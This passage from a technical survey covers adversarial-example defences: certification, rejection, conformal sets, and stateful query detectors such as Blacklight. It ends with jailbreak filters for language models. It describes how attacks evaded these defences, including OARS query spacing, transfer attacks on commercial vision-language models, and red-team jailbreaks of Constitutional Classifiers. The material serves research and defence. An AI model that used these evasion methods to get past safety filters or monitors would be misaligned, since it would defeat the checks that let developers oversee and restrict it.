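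A K that is too small is worse, because it makes the certificate false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the method Leino and colleagues use to compute their bounds is not guaranteed to be sound. The method repeatedly improves an estimate of each layer's factor, and if it stops too early, the estimate can be too low. The paper's own certifier computes sound bounds after training, and a computer has checked that its code is correct.

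Some networks have no finite K. Brau and colleagues explain that this is true of standard attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite K, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing, which underlies the calibration bounds of Emde and colleagues, works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no L2 change smaller than

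R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

This is the margin condition with Φ⁻¹(p) in place of the logits. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations relative to that boundary, so each Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most d/σ. The difference between two of them changes by at most 2d/σ, so K is 2/σ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p₁ and p₂ alone.

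The system can only estimate p₁ by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The calculation resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound on selective risk. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label and the user tolerates a failure chance of 0.001, p₁ is at least 0.933. With two labels, the certified radius is 1.5σ. To certify 3.8σ at the same failure chance, the system needs about 100,000 copies, all with the same label.

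The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results in per cent, with the best σ for each radius. The figures come from the first years of certified ImageNet classifiers and are now out of date. A change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixel values by eight brightness steps each.

| L2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
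| 3.0 | 44 | 12 |

A system that requires a radius of 1.0 would accept and correctly label 37% of all images, and reject another 20% that the classifier labels correctly. The table doesn't show how many of the remaining 43%, which the classifier mislabels, also get certificates. Selective risk could be anywhere from zero, if none do, to 43/80, or 54%, if all do. A paper on rejection should therefore report certified errors as well as certified accuracy.

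Any report of a guarantee for accepted decisions should include the rejections too. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts each failed certification as an abstention, because leaving these cases out would overstate the guarantee. But in its tests of attacks that extract private information, the system must always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the system refused to answer.

### Proving "correct or rejected"

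Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, gave a network an explicit "reject" label and trained it so that they could prove a limit on successful attacks. For a test image with correct label y, they have to show that every permitted change leads to either y or "reject". The answer may differ from one change to another, so proving that y always wins, or that "reject" always wins, would demand too much. The condition for each wrong label k is

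min over permitted changes of max(z_y − z_k, z_reject − z_k) ≥ 0,

which means that at least one of the two safe labels always scores as high as k.

They check this using interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where the permitted changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The next layer starts from that range. The ranges grow wider than necessary with each layer, because the method assumes all units can reach their extremes at once.

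The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, so to prove that the maximum in the condition is never negative, it is enough to find a weighting whose average is never negative. Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 + h and "reject" leads "dog" by 0.5 − h, where h can be anything from −1 to 1. Each lead can fall to −0.5, so neither label is guaranteed to beat "dog". But the average of the two leads is always 0.5, so for every h at least one of the labels beats "dog".

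This proof requires the correct label and the unaltered image, so it can give a statistic for a labelled test set, but a running system cannot use it for a new decision. The margin condition, however, can be checked on any input.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, added several "reject" labels to a classifier. Their simplest example has ordinary inputs near 0 on a line and adversarial ones near −10 and 10. A network without hidden layers and with one "reject" label can cut off only one side, so its error rate is about 34%. A second "reject" label reduces this to below 10%. In practice, several of these labels often caught the same attacks, so Baharlouei and colleagues penalised labels that contributed too little.

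The table gives their CIFAR-10 comparison, converted from error rates. Each cell shows the percentage of images classified correctly without an attack, then the percentage for which the method proved that every permitted change leads to the correct label or a rejection.

| Network | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection, interval bounds | 49.5 / 31.6 | 31.0 / 21.9 |
| No rejection, tighter training bounds | 46.0 / 33.1 | 33.9 / 23.2 |
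| One "reject" label | 44.4 / 36.4 | 33.6 / 32.1 |
| Several "reject" labels | 43.3 / 38.6 | 33.8 / 35.4 |
| The same, with a slower and more exact check | 43.3 / 42.5 | 33.8 / 37.2 |

The network with one "reject" label is the certified detector that Tramèr compared with a classifier at half the distance (37% against 39%). At 16/255 the figures are 32% and 33%, which is also consistent with the factor of two. Tramèr adds that the reduction means less for certified systems, because anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every permitted change. It would therefore not be surprising if a slow classifier had a higher certified accuracy than existing ones.

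The newer figures look better than they are. At 16/255, the proven share for the system with several "reject" labels is higher than its accuracy on unaltered images. This is possible only because an image counts as safe even if the system rejects the unaltered version. By that measure, a system that rejected everything would score 100%. Robust accuracy with rejection requires a correct label on the unaltered image, so here it cannot exceed the system's 33.8% accuracy on those images.

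The 42.5% bound at 8/255 implies that no attack can succeed on more than 57.6% of images, but Baharlouei and colleagues report a gradient attack that succeeded on 60.3%. The network in that test had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. If the bound is correct, the two tests must have used different networks or different rules for counting rejections.

Even if the reported results are correct, these certified detectors mislabel or reject more than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Training with interval bounds also takes a lot of computation, and Baharlouei and colleagues describe verifiable training as still limited to small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

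### Sets of labels instead of single labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees that, on average over inputs, the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers usually call this probability coverage, but "inclusion rate" is a clearer name because "coverage" can also mean the share of decisions that are accepted.

The method needs a score s(x, y) for how well a label y fits an input x, such as the softmax probability of y. It works as follows:

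1. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n calibration inputs.
2. Let q be the score at position α(n + 1) when these scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where α is the tolerated failure rate.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at least q.

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, q is the tenth-lowest score. Adding the score of the new input's correct label makes 100 scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the correct label only if that score is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the inputs carries no information.

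The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that a better score only makes the sets smaller. For the cat with softmax probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, q = 0.2 gives the set {cat} and q = 0.1 gives {cat, dog}.

A system could use these sets for rejection by accepting a decision only when its set contains a single label. But the overall inclusion rate need not hold for the accepted decisions. If the overall rate is 90% and half of all sets contain one label, all of the misses might be among those sets, and selective risk could be 20%. In general, the error rate among single-label sets is at most α divided by their share of all inputs.

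### Keeping the sets valid under attack

An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the new input after seeing it. A small change can push the correct label's score below q while the calibration scores stay unaltered, so the rank is no longer equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Tests in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* show that changes too faint to notice can greatly reduce the inclusion rate.

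Gendler and colleagues proposed the first robust version in 2022, according to *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025). For an altered input x̂, the method computes an upper limit on s(x, y) over all inputs x within ε of x̂ and includes label y in the robust set if this limit is at least q. The original input is within that distance, so every label in its ordinary set is also in the robust set for x̂. The robust set therefore contains the true label at least as often as the ordinary set does for unaltered inputs.

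The guarantee requires larger sets. If a Lipschitz bound shows that the attacker can change a score by at most c, the method in effect lowers the threshold from q to q − c. With q = 0.2, the cat's set is {cat} when c = 0, {cat, dog} when c = 0.1 and all three labels when c = 0.17. Once c reaches 0.2, the set includes every label for every input, so it meets the guarantee but conveys no information. With a hundred or a thousand labels, most softmax probabilities are close to zero, so the set can grow suddenly from a few labels to nearly all of them as c approaches q. Tighter limits on c therefore matter a great deal, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* obtains them with little computation by using networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

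Randomized smoothing can also provide the limits, but it normally needs many noisy copies of each input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy but gives a weaker guarantee. Earlier robust methods ensure that if the ordinary set contains the correct label before an attack, the robust set contains it afterwards. The single-copy method ensures this only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee, so the system must draw new noise after the input arrives.

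*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks the calibration inputs too, and reports that adversarial training makes the sets smaller. It derives conditions on the strength of the calibration attack under which the inclusion rate stays within a chosen tolerance of the target. But if the real attack is much more damaging than the one used for calibration, the rate may fall outside that tolerance. An upper limit on the score doesn't depend on how the two attacks compare, because it covers every change within the budget.

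An attacker may prefer to make the sets useless instead of wrong. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the change that most enlarges the set. If the system accepts only single-label sets, this attack forces rejections. A guaranteed inclusion rate does not protect against this, because larger sets include the correct label more often.

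### Rejecting arbitrary test inputs

The guarantees against attacks described so far all assume a small change to an ordinary input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any input. To allow this, it relies on transduction, as Palumbo and colleagues do, so the system receives the whole test batch before choosing which inputs to reject. It also assumes that there are only two labels, and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of functions and stays the same between training and testing.

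Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h from the class to the training examples.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many accepted test inputs.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, then return to step 2. Stop when no function disagrees with h on more than a share τ of the test inputs.

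The true rule is one of the functions that the algorithm considers in step 2, and it agrees with h on all training examples. If h mislabelled more than a share τ of the test inputs and the system accepted them, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument holds even if the attacker knows everything about h.

Ordinary inputs are mostly safe from rejection because the algorithm never rejects a region that contains a training example. A region that no training example happened to fall into is unlikely to contain many new ordinary inputs either. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of accepted errors and the share of original inputs rejected are both at most

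τ = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

For a VC dimension of d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a limit of smaller order than √(d/n) for every class. The VC dimension of a modern neural network can be in the millions, so with a million examples the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

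The bound on rejections covers only inputs that the attacker has not altered. If the attacker alters 30% of the batch, the system may reject all of those inputs, so total rejections can reach 30% plus τ. Natural changes can have the same effect, as when a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might reject most scans that show COVID-19. No absolute limit on rejections is possible, because rejection may be the right response.

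A batch is needed because someone who finds a single input that h mislabels can submit it thousands of times. A system that judges each input separately will accept all the copies or none, but in a batch the copies form a suspicious cluster in a region without training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters by repeating those that the classifier got wrong. In another test, they trained only on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the batch. They used a simplified version of a related algorithm, which decides what to reject without using training labels. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

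The assumption about the true rule also matters. If even the best function in the class mislabels a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

### When a correct label can be proved

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) distinguishes stability certificates from correctness certificates. Balcan and colleagues proposed correctness certificates for poisoned training data in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) and extended them to altered test inputs in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023). Like Goldwasser and colleagues, they assume that the true rule belongs to a known class. Their systems can evaluate a single input because they accept a label only if every function that might be the true rule assigns that label to the input.

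Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval on the number line and "no" outside it. The training examples at 3, 4 and 5 are "yes", and those at 1 and 8 are "no". The interval must start somewhere between 1 and 3 and end somewhere between 5 and 8. Every interval that fits the examples therefore gives "yes" from 3 to 5 and "no" up to 1 and from 8 onward. The system can prove its answer in these regions and rejects every input between 1 and 3 or between 5 and 8.

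It can also give a radius with its answer. If the input is 4.5, every possible rule labels everything within 0.5 of it "yes". An attacker who moved the input by up to 0.5 must have started from a point that is also "yes", so the label is correct for the original as well. For one definition of a successful attack, Balcan and colleagues prove that the provable region is exactly the region where all functions that fit the training data agree, so no other method could safely accept more.

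For poisoned training data, the guarantee specifies a share of the training examples instead of a distance. The label is correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share, so the system has to consider every function that disagrees with at most that share of the examples. If one of the five labels in the interval example may be corrupted, the true interval might begin just before 4 or end just after it, or either "no" example might be false. The only point where all the possible rules still agree is 4.

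This region grows with more training examples and shrinks with a more flexible class. A large neural network can usually be trained to fit its training images perfectly while giving a new image any chosen label. If the class contains all such networks, they agree on almost no labels beyond the training examples, so a system that accepts only provably correct labels would have to reject nearly every new image.

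## Does detection help against attackers who know less?

Certificates hold against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but they greatly reduce accuracy and coverage. Real attackers often know less. A company that offers a classifier online can keep the network's weights and the detector's parameters on its own servers, so outsiders cannot compute gradients from them. An attacker can still build a copy of the system and attack the copy, or send inputs to the real system and learn from its answers.

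### Attacking a copy

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker who knows what type of detector the defender uses and how to train it, but has neither the trained detector nor its training data. They split the MNIST training images in half, trained the defender's network on one half and the attacker's substitute on the other, and attacked the substitute with full knowledge of it. They then gave the resulting images to the defender's network. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others trained for the same task.

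Without a detector, 98% of the attacks transferred, with an average L2 change of 5.1. When both networks had the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, 98% still transferred, with an average change of 5.3. An attacker with full knowledge had needed only 2.26. Keeping the parameters secret therefore more than doubled the change an attacker needed. With the parameters secret, adding the detector raised that change by only 4%.

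Secrecy did little to protect the other detectors either. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, 84% of attacks transferred to a detector network that uses the classifier's internal features. Making the classifier more confident in the wrong label raised this to 98%, with changes that were 28% larger but still invisible to people. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Attacks on the dropout detector transferred 90% of the time, or 98% if the average change rose from 3.68 to 4.23.

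These substitutes were trained with the same procedure as the real systems, and mostly on equally good data. An attacker without such data might do worse.

### Watching for similar queries

An attacker with no good substitute can estimate gradients from the service's answers. The NES attack sends n slightly different versions of an image x and computes

gradient ≈ (1/(σn)) × Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ,

where L is the loss, each uᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. If versions with a brighter corner tend to have a higher loss, the attack brightens the corner. Each step takes many queries, all of them nearly the same image, and ordinary users rarely send so many near-copies.

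A detector can look for this pattern instead of judging each image alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an early one that compared each query with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if they were too similar. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that it flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, so attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Their own detector, Blacklight, compares queries from all accounts:

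1. Round every pixel value to coarse steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes most faint changes.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and turn each window into a number, using a hash function with a secret key. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 numbers.
3. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of these 50 numbers match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

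If two images differ in ten scattered values after rounding, at most 200 of the 3,053 windows change, and about 47 of the 50 numbers should still match. The service replaces the key whenever it clears its records, so the design can be public, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires.

Blacklight flagged four kinds of attack after two to seven queries on average, and the slower Boundary attack after 19 to 48. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%, and a million fingerprints took up about 2 GB. An attacker could wait for the service to clear its records after each rejection, but with daily clearing even the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

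### Learning from rejections

Li, Shan and colleagues also tried disguising the queries with random noise. At every noise level, the attack either failed or had at least one query flagged. But an attacker with many accounts can lose some queries and keep going, and can learn something about the detector from each rejection.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, turned this into a general method called OARS. The attacker first tests how far apart queries must be for the service to usually accept them. The attacker then runs the attack with queries that far apart, drawing a new query whenever the service rejects one. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Blacklight and the average number of queries in successful attacks. NES and Square use the service's probabilities, while the others need only its labels.

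| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, OARS | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% (145) | 0% | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 0% | 38% (4,262) |

Blacklight's windows help explain why such small differences are enough. A window's number changes if any of its 20 values crosses a rounding step. If every value shifts by two brightness levels, and the values are spread evenly within the steps of 50 levels, a window keeps its number with a probability of 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Only about 22 of the 50 numbers then match, so the service accepts the query. The budget in these tests allowed changes of about 13 levels.

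Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries without the detector and 1,540 with it. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time. With a second query detector added, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. Attackers did not need OARS against the older account-banning detector, because they could finish an ordinary attack with two to 21 accounts.

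### Newer query detectors

Blacklight compares pixel values, so a detector that compares what the images show might be harder to evade. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP's image network to give nearly identical features to different versions of the same photograph, including adversarial ones. If a query's features are too similar to those of an earlier query from any account, the service can return the earlier answer, so the attacker learns little.

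In tests with seven ordinary attacks on five image datasets, AdvQDet flagged attacks after 2.7 queries on average, and none succeeded. Six OARS attacks also had a success rate of 0% against AdvQDet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 37% to 100% against Blacklight. Early detection alone does not show that a defense works, because Blacklight flagged the OARS version of the Boundary attack on CIFAR-10 after about three queries and the attack still succeeded every time.

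Wang and colleagues also attacked AdvQDet with full knowledge of its image network. They write that these attacks were flagged within five queries and took about 100 times as many queries to converge, but this doesn't show that a patient attacker would fail. They don't report a measured false-positive rate, and features that ignore rotation and cropping could also match two tourists' photographs of the same building.

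Storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 190 GB. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 2.6 to 8.3 milliseconds, so an exhaustive search of all 100 million would take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. Approximate search could be faster.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a system meant mainly to avoid flagging similar but harmless queries. Successive frames from a security camera, for example, look alike, but the classifier's probabilities for them shouldn't drift steadily, as they do when an attacker is pushing an image toward another label. The system first looks for similar queries, using coarser and partly random rounding. It then statistically tests their probabilities for a pattern over time and raises an alarm only if it finds one.

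On sequences of 50 queries, the system flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 100 camera sequences, while Blacklight flagged at least 96 of the camera sequences. Lee, Fang and Chang also tested longer streams that mixed attacks with harmless images. On ImageNet, they report that an average of 6% of the flagged queries were harmless. They call this share the false-positive rate in that test, and it depends on how common attacks are in the stream.

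The system identified attacks within 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier after 17 queries on average, so some attacks might succeed before the system detects them.

The evidence that this system resists OARS is weak. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but the test used only 20 images from each collection, and zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks, so the new versions were probably weaker. They also targeted only the similarity check. The full system raises an alarm only if it also detects drift in the probabilities, so an attacker could try to hide that drift instead.

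### Attacks that need only one query

Query detectors cannot stop an attacker who develops an adversarial image entirely on a substitute model and sends only the final version to the target. Li, Shan and colleagues considered these transfer attacks a smaller threat, citing low success rates and effective defences. Feng and colleagues excluded them as a separate problem, and Wang and colleagues list them as a limitation of AdvQDet.

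Transfer attacks have since worked against large commercial systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran the standard gradient attack on several public CLIP models and gave the resulting images to commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or miss prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The attackers knew nothing about the models' weights or design. An attacker could test images privately before using them in public, so the reported rates may understate the threat.

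### Filters for language models

Companies that offer language models use detection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide information its developer wants it to withhold. Classifiers can screen both the prompts and the model's answers. The attacker may write anything, so there is no perturbation budget and Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply. Detection also has an advantage here that it lacks in image classification, because a dangerous answer has to contain dangerous information that a filter can look for, while a wrong label looks like any other label.

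In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters built at Anthropic. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and the developers vary these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They use the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop an answer midway.

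To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had raised an alarm.

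The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the filters. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. These figures don't describe the system used in the human test. The 95% also applies to single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

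Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that filters that check prompts and answers separately miss some answers that are recognisably harmful only alongside the prompt, so they built an exchange classifier that reads both together. The table counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. I is the compute used by the separate filters.

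| System | Successful attacks | Queries by testers | Attacks per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | I |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1.5 × I |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.28 × I |

The exchange classifier's lower rate could be due to chance, since 226,000 queries at the old rate would have produced only about four successful attacks. The two-stage version had a similar rate, which makes a real improvement more likely, although its testers had different questions and rewards.

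The two-stage version saves money by screening everything with a small classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The average cost is

c₁ + a × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large classifiers and a is the share of traffic sent on. With c₁ about a third of c₂ and a about 10%, this comes to 0.43c₂, less than half the cost of using the large classifier for everything. Newer models and other optimisations provided the rest of the saving.

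The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. The system used a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial alongside the live service. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the guarded model answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

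Such results depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks overcame most of the published filters and other defences they tested.

### Higher costs and false assurance

Sharma and colleagues defend imperfect filters by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss only 1%. But an attacker can search for inputs that both miss, as OARS did with two query detectors. An attack has to pass both filters when the prompt and answer are filtered separately, but in the two-stage version, an attack that fools the small classifier never reaches the large one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore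 set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though this sends many harmless exchanges to the large classifier.

A layer's value depends on how much harder it makes an attack. Adding a dollar to the cost of an attack's queries would deter almost nobody. Testers found four attacks on the separate language-model filters that got answers to all the questions in at least half the usual detail, and each took 27 hours on average. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. That much work is enough to stop most casual misuse, but a determined group could put in the time, and anyone who learns of a working jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

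Filters can also make successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that evading the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with another. The large difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The case against relying on detection is that operators may neglect other defenses once they have it. Feng and colleagues worry that query detectors will be "falsely relied on" in real systems. An operator who saw Blacklight's 0% attack success rates might decide that adversarial training was no longer worth its loss of accuracy. The classifier would then be easier to fool with a transferred image, which the query detector would accept because it resembled no earlier query.
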